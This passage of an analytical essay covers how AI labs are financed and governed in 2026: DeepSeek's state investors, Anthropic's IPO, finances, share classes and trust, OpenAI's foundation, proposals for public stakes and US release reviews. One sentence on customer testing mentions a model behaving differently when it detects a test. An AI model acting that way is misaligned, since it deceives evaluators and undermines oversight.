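They can't easily do so, because nearly all the outside investors are limited partners. Hangzhou Chengce, a company 99% owned by Liang, manages the partnerships for both rounds and makes their decisions. 智东西 reported in *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) that Hangzhou Chengce's stake in the October partnership fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when the outside investors joined, but it stayed on as manager. Liang thus owns or manages more than 90% of DeepSeek, including nearly all the shares bought with state money.

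According to a summary by 东方财富网, all the June investors except the National AI Industry Investment Fund also had to invest through an entity held by Liang, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed on a stock exchange sooner. Chinese venture investors more typically ask for a redemption clause so they can exit early. The lock-up also makes it harder for investors to pressure management by threatening to sell.

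The October round kept the partnership structure and the same manager. It is unclear from published accounts whether it also kept the five-year lock-up or an explicit waiver of voting rights. A waiver would matter little in practice while Liang's company manages the partnership, but a lock-up would restrict when investors could leave.

DeepSeek had more bargaining power than its investors in both rounds. 杨 reports that some investors in October asked for better terms and learned there was almost no room to negotiate. They also received little information about the company. DeepSeek vetted the people behind the funds and rejected one investor whom several fund managers had been competing to sign up.

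The National AI Industry Investment Fund is the exception because it owns its shares directly. A direct shareholder can normally vote and inspect the company's accounts, but the fund holds only 0.39% of the shares, so these rights give it almost no power over decisions. A small shareholder can still have a board seat or a veto if the company's articles or a private agreement grant one. Reports on the two rounds mention neither a board seat nor a veto for the fund, but DeepSeek has not disclosed the terms.

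The National AI Industry Investment Fund may have taken a direct stake because its own rules did not allow it to invest through the partnership. According to 杨, a similar restriction kept one state investor out of the October round. DeepSeek may have made an exception for the fund to get its endorsement. A wish to supervise the lab would also explain the direct stake. China Mobile and other state companies joined the partnership, so no general rule keeps state money out of it.

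### How other labs compare

State investors joined more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from about ten a year before 2018, according to the South Korean outlet Digital Today. The terms of these deals vary with how badly a company needs the money.

01.AI, founded by former Google China head Kai-Fu Lee, was in a weaker position than DeepSeek. In October 2026 it secured several hundred million yuan from state-backed investors in Hangzhou and its Linping district. In return, it will move its headquarters to Linping and build a centre there to help businesses adopt AI, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026). A month earlier, 01.AI had stopped offering its own models through its public platform. It now adapts models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai for business customers, and earns about half its revenue outside China.

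DeepSeek is also based in Hangzhou. The national fund invested at least twice as much in DeepSeek over the two rounds as 01.AI received, with no reported demand for an office or a factory, probably because investors were competing for DeepSeek's shares. A headquarters in Linping may suit 01.AI anyway, so the condition may not have been much of a burden.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, lies between the two. It raised $700 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $10 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund invested later, in the F round described earlier, at a valuation of $35 billion. The investors in that round together received about a tenth of the company, so the fund must have bought less than that, even if it led the round.

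Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax can also raise money on the stock market, because both have listed in Hong Kong. In June 2026 Zhipu had a market value of $95 billion and MiniMax $17.7 billion, according to Jiang. At that price Zhipu could have raised about $950 million, or 6.4 billion yuan, by selling new shares worth 1% of its value. That is more than the National AI Industry Investment Fund's visible investments in all companies over its first 21 months.

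A listed lab doesn't have to accept a city's conditions to raise that kind of money, as long as its share price holds up. But it can't choose its shareholders as DeepSeek did, because state-owned investors can buy its shares on the exchange like anyone else.

### Do good firms want state investors?

DeepSeek's treatment of its investors suggests that a company with plenty of offers will take state money but try to avoid state interference. In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023) tested for this preference among managers of the Chinese venture capital and private-equity funds that invest in companies.

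Government investors differ from private ones in many ways, such as being larger and favouring different regions. This makes it hard to tell from ordinary data whether a manager who accepts government money wants the government as a partner or just wants a big investor. The researchers needed to vary the government connection while holding everything else constant.

In late 2019 the researchers worked with Zero2IPO, a Chinese company that sells data on the industry and introduces fund managers to investors. They sent a survey to 1,600 fund-management firms, and the 688 that responded each rated 20 invented investor profiles. A computer assembled the profiles from randomly chosen statements about the investor's size, location, age, interests and links to government. One sample investor was "established by a state-owned firm funded by the provincial government".

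The managers knew the profiles were hypothetical, but they had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors. They scored their interest in each investor from 1 to 10. They were instructed to assume that the investor already wanted to work with them, so that a low score would not simply mean they expected to be rejected.

The average score was 6.4, and a government connection lowered it by 0.11 points. The reaction depended on the level of government:

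- Links to the central government lowered the score by 0.33 points.
- Links to a provincial government lowered it by 0.11.
- Links to a local government raised it by about 0.11, but this could easily have been chance.

Privately owned firms rated government investors 0.17 points lower, while firms with some state ownership were indifferent. The dislike was strongest among the private firms with the best investment records.

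These effects are small. The average penalty was around a twentieth of the typical variation in scores, which was about 2 points. SCCEI's *Do China’s Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?* instead highlights the estimate that a typical manager would give up nearly $70 million of investment to avoid a government investor. Colonnelli and colleagues derived that figure from how strongly managers preferred large investors to small ones, and they acknowledge that their design can't measure such amounts precisely.

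The difference between private and state-owned firms is also less certain. Some managers give high scores to everyone. After the researchers adjusted for this, the average penalty fell to 0.08 points and the gap between private and state-owned firms was no longer statistically clear, but the stronger reaction against the central government barely changed.

The researchers surveyed 361 of the firms again in 2021 to find out why they felt this way. The most common complaint was that government investors interfere in investment decisions. The most common benefit was support from local government, which can speed up permits and provide tax breaks, and this would explain why managers didn't mind local investors. Relatively few chose short time horizons as the main drawback, although Wang's account of state funds centers on their impatience.

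A parallel survey asked 312 investors to rate hypothetical fund managers. Already having government investors raised a manager's score by 0.65 points, more than any other characteristic tested. A fund manager who dislikes dealing with the government may therefore still gain from it, because the connection appeals to other investors. Beraja and colleagues similarly found that private investors followed the state into young AI firms.

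Colonnelli and colleagues conclude that state investors may end up with weaker partners because the best private firms turn them down. The usual explanations are corruption or poor judgement. Such refusals could also partly explain why government funds bought into AI firms that had fewer products than privately backed firms.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about AI labs, because its participants were fund managers and they answered before much of the foreign and private money in China disappeared. A start-up with no other offers has little choice about whose money it takes. The strongest labs in 2026 did have other offers, so the fund managers with the best records are the closest comparison to them.

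DeepSeek fits the results in most respects. It relied on its founder's money for as long as it could, took very little from the state in June, and accepted a larger amount in October through a structure that left Liang in charge. But its one direct outside shareholder is a central-government fund, the type of investor the managers liked least. DeepSeek may have valued the political support or found the fund hard to refuse.

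### Control over foreign investors

The government can also decide who else invests in a lab, whether or not it owns shares. In late April 2026 the NDRC, China's planning agency, told the Chinese model developers Moonshot AI, ByteDance and StepFun not to accept American capital without government approval. The instruction followed Meta's $2 billion deal to buy Manus, an AI-agent start-up with Chinese founders, Digital Today reported.

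American rules had restricted many of these investments since January 2025. The Chinese instruction can stop deals that American law still allows, and it would remain in force if Washington relaxed its rules. It also covers ByteDance, which can fund its models from profits and has little need for a state investor.

The instruction came as foreign investors were returning to China. In the first quarter of 2026, investors using foreign currency made 210 deals there across all industries, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The disclosed value of those deals rose almost sixfold to 67.3 billion yuan, about 29% of all private investment that quarter. Much of this money may not have been American, and the instruction, as reported, does not cover investors from other countries.

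Removing some bidders gives the remaining ones more bargaining power over a lab. This would hardly affect DeepSeek, which turned investors away in October. But a lab with few offers might have to accept a city's demand for a new headquarters if an American fund that made no such demand could not get approval.

Officials can also exert control when labs sell shares in mainland China, because the securities regulator must clear their listings. DeepSeek has reportedly hired CITIC Securities, one of its state-linked shareholders, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, and planned to begin the process before the end of 2026. If the regulator clears the listing, the June investors' five-year lock-up will end early, and DeepSeek will have shareholders whom Liang did not choose.

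## What private investors ask of American labs

DeepSeek had so many offers in 2026 that Liang Wenfeng could take billions from outsiders and still keep voting control. The leading American labs have been in a similar position. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised $172 billion in venture funding in the first quarter of 2026, while all other AI companies worldwide raised $83.5 billion. Investors who wanted a large stake in a frontier lab had few labs to choose from, and those who invested in Anthropic have very weak voting rights. Investors still have a good deal of influence, because the labs can only pay for their planned spending if they grow fast.

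### Venture rounds, loans and parent companies

Anthropic raised $65 billion in a venture round in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The new investors therefore got about 6.7% of the company.

Venture investors usually ask for a say in some decisions too. Before Anthropic listed on the stock exchange, its venture investors elected one of the company's seven directors. An older version of its charter required either that director or 61% of the board to approve certain matters listed in a confidential agreement. That rule was no longer in the charter by October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026). The charter still protected investors against dilution if their director objected to certain new share issues, and they may have had other rights in unpublished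 agreements.

Labs also borrow. Amazon held convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and these became Anthropic shares when the company listed. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers loans to help it pay the rent, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Large debts make it harder for a lab to get through a bad year, because repayments fall due whatever its revenue.

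Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams get their money from their parent companies instead of funding rounds, and the parents' management decides how much. Outside shareholders can't easily vote the spending down because the founders of both companies hold shares with extra votes. But outside shareholders can sell their shares, and the share price matters more now that profits no longer cover either company's spending. xAI can also draw on its parent, SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

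### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors bought $93.5 billion of them at $83 each, and that about $91.6 billion of that went to the company. It also sold $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees, more than nine times what private investors put into all Chinese AI companies in 2025.

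The sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That is 22 times its annualised revenue for the third quarter. To earn 10% a year for ten years, an investor needs the company to be worth about $3.9 trillion by 2036, if it pays no dividends and issues no new shares.

Investors who doubt that a lab can grow that much may still buy, but at a lower price. Anthropic's valuation fell short of the $2 trillion expected earlier, and OpenAI lowered the valuation it sought from private investors to $1.25 trillion.

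### Suppliers that buy shares

Five of the seven companies in the private sale already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, so some of the money they invest comes back to them. Google, for example, paid about $10 billion for shares, and Anthropic pays Google for cloud computing, which Google reports as revenue. By early November Anthropic had committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), 12 times what Google paid for the new shares.

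Circular deals can make demand look stronger than it is, because when a supplier helps pay for its own sales, those sales are weaker evidence of what end customers want. They also concentrate risk. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Google could lose a major customer and much of the value of its 13.4% stake at the same time.

Suppliers provide a fairly small part of Anthropic's money. Their $26 billion is less than two-fifths of what the company owes under its commitments over the following year, and Anthropic took in $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter alone. Zinner notes that Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of the suppliers' money under earlier agreements, so Anthropic got that part sooner and gave up the same amount of later financing.

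AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in stages, as Anthropic received and began using its chips. Like Chinese cities that require a company to open a local office, AMD wanted its investment to bring it business. AMD's condition probably does less harm to a lab, which needs chips anyway, though it could lead the lab to choose AMD's chips over better ones.

Suppliers have little formal control over Anthropic. Amazon, which owns 14.6%, Google and the other companies in the private sale hold shares without votes on general matters. Suppliers have more power through their contracts, which determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't mean a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The company also spreads its purchases across Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which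 should reduce each supplier's bargaining power. But Google and SpaceX build competing models, so Anthropic depends on rivals for some of its computing power.

### Revenue and losses

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publish its accounts, so outsiders now know far more about Anthropic's finances than about those of labs that remain private.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
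|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | | −$1.7bn |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | 144% | +$1.0bn |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | 47% | −$0.6bn |

These figures come from Rijo's report on the 2 November filing. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to the $5 billion it spent on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

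Anthropic's net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion. Nearly all of it was an accounting effect, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). When the company's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed to holders of its convertible notes, and it had to record the increase as a loss. Its cash flow for the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic, by its own adjusted measure, made a profit of about 11 cents per dollar. Companies choose what to leave out of adjusted results, so this comparison is approximate.

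The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, but that figure includes the full value of sales through partners and OpenAI's does not, so the comparison exaggerates Anthropic's lead.

### Thirteen years of sales

In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, almost all for computing power and infrastructure. That equals roughly 13 years of sales at its third-quarter pace. By 10 November the total had risen to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) shows that the payments are scheduled very unevenly.

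| Period | Commitments | Average per year | Share of annualised third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months from October 2026 | $70.7bn | $71bn | 104% |
| October 2027 to end of 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn | 173% |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3bn | $30bn | 44% |

The hardest years are therefore 2028 to 2030, when existing commitments alone will cost 73% more than Anthropic was earning in the third quarter, before salaries and other expenses. Two more quarters of 47% growth would more than double its revenue, enough to cover those commitments. Mowshowitz also counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, and the $117 billion from the share sales would bring that to about $248 billion, three and a half times the first year's commitments.

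Anthropic's customers have committed to far less than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Many of these customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending whether or not it uses the capacity. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, about 15% of its own commitments due in the first year.

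Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explained why the company takes this risk. It has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will produce. If it orders too little, it may lose customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had to rent extra computers at short notice because it had ordered too little.

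### What fixed bills do to a lab's decisions

Large fixed costs make delay expensive. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If one new model had produced all of that growth, releasing it three months later could have cost the company up to $5.4 billion in revenue, while its payments for computing power continued. The loss would probably be smaller, because customers would keep using older models and some would buy later. Anthropic can afford such a delay with its present reserves, and at the end of November it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. A lab with OpenAI's losses would find waiting harder, since it has to persuade investors to cover more of its costs.

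The prices labs charge depend on how busy their chips are. Once a lab has paid for capacity, answering another question on an idle chip costs it very little, so selling at almost any price is better than leaving the chip unused. If demand weakened, several labs with idle chips could end up in a price war like the one among Chinese cloud companies. Anthropic warns investors that it may have to cut prices. When capacity is short, a lab has reason to charge more or limit use.

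Fixed costs also affect what a lab sells. Anthropic has been offering businesses discounts for signing multi-year contracts that they can't cancel and that set a minimum spend. Products that use a lot of computing power, such as coding agents, bring in more revenue under usage-based pricing. But some organisations have already pulled back because of the cost, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. Forrester expects the listing to force Anthropic to choose between spending on its research plans, perhaps at a loss, and delivering results to public investors.

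In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, four times the $2.4 billion it spent serving customers. Cutting research would be the quickest way to improve profits. But in Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own AI research. Investors who want long-term growth may therefore push the lab to develop more powerful models faster, even if they don't mind waiting for profits.

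### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted legal structures meant to keep investors from having final authority over decisions. Each is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate the difference between an ordinary corporation and a public benefit corporation. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that its directors had a duty to sell, even if they believed he would run it badly. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered whether he was a suitable owner.

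Public benefit corporation status doesn't change who appoints the directors or give anyone outside the company a veto. Shareholders still have the exclusive right to elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concluded that the legal form allowed directors to consider the public but gave them little incentive to do so. Nobody knows how the status will work at companies as large as the leading AI labs. Listed companies that already have it, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are tiny by comparison. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

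### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees elect four of the company's seven directors, though one seat requires additional approval. They acquired this power gradually. The original plan let them elect one of five directors at first, and more as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

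The listing added a second check on outside investors. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company divides its shares into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote between them |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
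| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of seven directors |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose all three. Venture investors no longer have a seat of their own. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days. If a majority of the founders can't agree on a vote, their share follows the votes of the Class A holders, which would give public investors real influence.

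Anthropic's trustees can't veto the release of a model. The company rules out any role for them in daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They advise the company, receive advance notice of some major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and can replace the directors they elected. They could therefore change the company's course, but only by electing directors willing to do so.

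The trustees are entitled to choose most of the board, but their directors have not always held a majority. According to loops, one of the trustees' four board seats was empty in early October 2026, which left three directors chosen by the trustees and three by shareholders. Amodei had the deciding vote in a tie.

The trustees appoint their own successors, so investors can't replace them directly, but the trustees' independence is still open to question. In August one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who hopes for a job at the company might hesitate to confront its managers, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he ever hesitated. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI safety research group. The four in place at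 the listing were a health charity's chief executive, a national security expert, a former head of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look suited to good corporate governance but not especially to AI safety.

Shareholders can also override the trust. Anthropic's original design let a large enough supermajority of them change the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent, and Mowshowitz thinks the new structure lets the founders and employees do so together. No dispute between the trustees and the founders has yet become public, so it is unclear who would win one.

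### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI gave its non-profit parent stronger formal powers when it restructured in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove all the directors of the for-profit company. Its safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, a power that Anthropic's trustees lack. OpenAI also promised Delaware's attorney general that on safety and security matters its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

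But the foundation has a financial interest in the company's success. It held about 26% of the company after the restructuring, so it has more to give away when the shares rise. Most of its directors also sat on the for-profit company's board, so if they had intervened, they would have been judging their own decisions.

A board's formal power over an AI lab may mean little if staff and investors oppose its decisions. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. OpenAI's foundation can now veto releases, but that power has not faced a comparable public test. Staff with valuable shares and investors with large sums at stake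 would still have strong reasons to resist a veto.

### Do customers reward safety?

Private funding might encourage safety without a special legal structure. A company that relies on a model to write software or keep its accounts loses money when the model makes mistakes, so it has good reason to pay more for a reliable one. Anthropic argues that safety and commercial success often support each other, since sales also pay for the advanced models that its safety researchers study.

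Customers seem to react quickly to quality they can see. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that users disliked and concerns about how long the company kept their data. Customers can end their contracts at short notice, which makes Anthropic's revenue uncertain but also gives it a reason to fix such problems. Rijo reports that about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year. Businesses of that size have the money to test a model before they rely on it.

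Customers will mostly test a model on their own work. A bank that uses one for accounting is unlikely to discover whether it would help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. The bank would also have little reason to pay to find out, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Anthropic makes much the same argument for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, saying that customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate with a company over what affects them, but the general public can't.

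Some customers may prefer a less cautious model, since refusals annoy them immediately and almost no one sees the misuse that refusals prevent. Kreps says American labs might relax their safeguards as competition grows from open Chinese models that answer almost anything.

Listing on the stock exchange reveals some risks that customers can't see. In its November filing, Anthropic warned that its models might soon accelerate AI progress enough to meet a threshold in its safety policy. Securities law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, so a danger to the public that wouldn't affect the company's finances could go unmentioned.

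## The US government as customer, shareholder and gatekeeper

Anthropic's outside investors have little say over which models it releases. The US government has much more, although it provides only a tiny part of the company's revenue. Federal agencies buy models from the leading labs, and in 2026 officials discussed taking shares in them. That summer, officials decided when some of the newest models could go on sale.

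### A small customer

Federal spending on AI is growing quickly from a low base. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counted 1,743 contracts whose descriptions mentioned AI and that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had formally committed $7.2 billion under them, or a little under $3 billion a year. If agencies place every order the contracts allow, the total will reach $91.8 billion, 98.9% of it from the Defense Department.

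These figures cover far more than frontier labs. Large, established contractors hold much of the value, and some of them build the labs' models into the systems they sell. The figures leave out grants and any contract whose description doesn't mention AI, so they aren't comparable with Stanford HAI's figure of $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2025), announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI agents for national security work. Anthropic's agreement was for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

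At the time, $100 million a year was a meaningful sum for Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that the company's annualised revenue grew 47-fold between early 2025 and May 2026, to nearly $47 billion. That puts it at about $1 billion in early 2025, so the Pentagon agreement could have added up to a tenth to Anthropic's revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in about $185 million a day, more than the agreement could bring in over a year.

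The government's main programme for using AI in research is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. It began at the Energy Department, and more than 15 agencies now contribute money, data or research facilities. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the Energy Department had selected 278 projects by July 2026.

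| Federal commitment | Amount | Days for Anthropic to take in the same sum |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement with one lab (CDAO) | up to $200m | 1 |
| Genesis Mission (White House) | over $5bn | 27 |
| All contracts described as AI, September 2023 to March 2026 (Denford and colleagues) | $7.2bn | 39 |

In the Genesis Mission, some of the support goes from companies to the government. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the partners. FedScoop reported that these partners signed memorandums of understanding, which usually record intentions without obliging anyone to pay. By July 2026, members of the programme's consortium had promised more than $800 million in support, including computing credits and access to models, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). A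 lab that lends its models to government scientists may hope to win them as paying customers later.

The government matters as a customer largely because of the private companies that work for it. In 2026 Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that a full federal ban could cost it several billion dollars of revenue that year, at least ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers. Anthropic was suing over the ban, so it had reason to estimate the damage generously, but the government did not rebut the figures. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the ban, worried about the consequences of working with the company.

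### Proposals for a public stake

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first proposed to the Trump administration in early 2025 that the government should own part of the labs. By early July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, he was proposing that OpenAI and every other leading American developer each give the government 5% of their shares. The plan was modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays the state's residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part.

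Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a bill on 2 June that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to Americans and give the public voting rights and seats on the companies' boards.

Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year, Tom's Hardware reports. For a half stake in the companies to be worth $7 trillion, the companies must be worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth about $1.8 trillion in their spring funding rounds, so most of the fund's value would have to come from bigger companies. Paying $1,000 to each of about 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, nearly 5% of the fund. A 5% stake in OpenAI and Anthropic, paid out at the same rate, would give each American about $13 a year.

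President Trump said on 5 June that the public could become a partner of the AI companies. He was discussing stakes that companies would give up voluntarily, but said of Sanders that on economics "we have certain things that aren't that far apart", according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. Later in June, *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported that Trump was still exploring the idea. His administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 companies, Lichtenberg notes, citing the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. One of them is the chipmaker Intel.

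The government got its Intel shares under an existing law on chip subsidies. A deal with the labs would probably need a new act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, which described the talks in early July as very preliminary. When Anthropic listed in November, none of its five classes of shares was for the government. A public fund can now buy Anthropic's ordinary shares on the Nasdaq, whereas Altman and Sanders both proposed that the public get shares for free.

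### The case for public ownership and the case against

If AI takes over much of people's work, income will move from workers to the owners of AI companies. A tax on profits might recover little of that income for years, because a lab can lose money while its value rises. OpenAI, for example, was worth hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026 despite its losses. A public fund would share in that value from the start. According to Axios, Anthropic has supported the related idea of accounts that would give everyone some capital, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens.

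Sanders also wants the public to have power over the labs, and argues that public shares would let the government block decisions that could harm Americans (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Private shareholders lose money when a lab delays a dangerous model and bear little of the harm if the lab releases it. A government that owned shares would have to consider both the lost money and the harm.

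A large stake doesn't guarantee control, however. Under Anthropic's present charter, the founders' special share holds a majority of the general vote, so half of the Class A shares would carry about a quarter of it. Sanders's fund could not outvote the founders unless the law overrode that arrangement. Altman's 5% would carry about 2.5% of the general vote.

David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI "czar", objects to the government having this power at all. In the posts Ma quotes, he warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. A government that owned the leading models could use them to watch citizens, enforce political conformity and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour. He thought officials might turn them against conservatives, and control of a stake would pass to whichever party won the next election. Sacks's warning applies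 much more strongly to a fund with half the votes than to one with 5% and no board seat. But the events of 2026 showed that a government can put heavy pressure on a lab without owning any of it.

Some investors doubt that the public would gain much. One with shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a move to win the administration's favour. Other critics would rather tax the companies' profits or each token, the small unit of text by which labs measure and charge for use.

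### The conflict of interest in numbers

The law professor Angela Zhang argued in The Wire China that a government that owns shares in a lab may hesitate to act against it on safety, competition or content. She also warned that government stakes could make labs too big to fail. China has the same problem in principle, since a state fund owns a small part of DeepSeek, but Zhang thinks the Chinese government invests mainly to coordinate a whole supply chain. For example, DeepSeek has been adapting its models to Huawei's chips.

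The 5% stake OpenAI offered the government was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. If officials delayed a model and the valuation fell by a tenth, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on its shares, so those officials would have a financial reason to approve the release. With the 50% stake Sanders proposed, the loss would be $42.6 billion.

The smaller loss, about $12.50 per American, would hardly affect the federal budget. Officials wouldn't pay it themselves, but they would have to explain why a fund that paid voters a dividend had lost value, perhaps shortly before an election.

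A responsible government would compare the loss on its stake with the harm the delay prevented. If waiting removed a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, it would save the country $10 billion on average. That is more than twice the loss on a 5% stake but less than a quarter of the loss on a 50% stake. These figures are invented, and a government would probably consider more than money when lives were at risk. But they show why a larger stake gives the public a stronger financial reason to allow a release, even as it gives them more power to stop it.

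The federal government already has some financial interest in the labs' success because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. But if customers leave OpenAI for Google, it can collect the tax from Google instead. A government that owned shares only in OpenAI would lose from the same switch, and might be tempted to delay Google's models or approve OpenAI's too quickly. Altman's plan for every lab to contribute would reduce this temptation and give the government a stake in the growth of the whole industry.

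### Permission to release a model

In June 2026 the government began to directly influence when labs released models. On 2 June, Trump issued an executive order asking labs to submit their most advanced models for a 30-day government review before public release. Lichtenberg stresses that the review was voluntary and that Trump had earlier backed out of signing a reportedly stronger order.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls limit what companies can supply to foreigners. According to Tom's Hardware, the government had previously applied them to AI hardware but never to a model. The models went offline worldwide, including for American customers. Access returned on 1 July.

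OpenAI then delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited its initial release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. An October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

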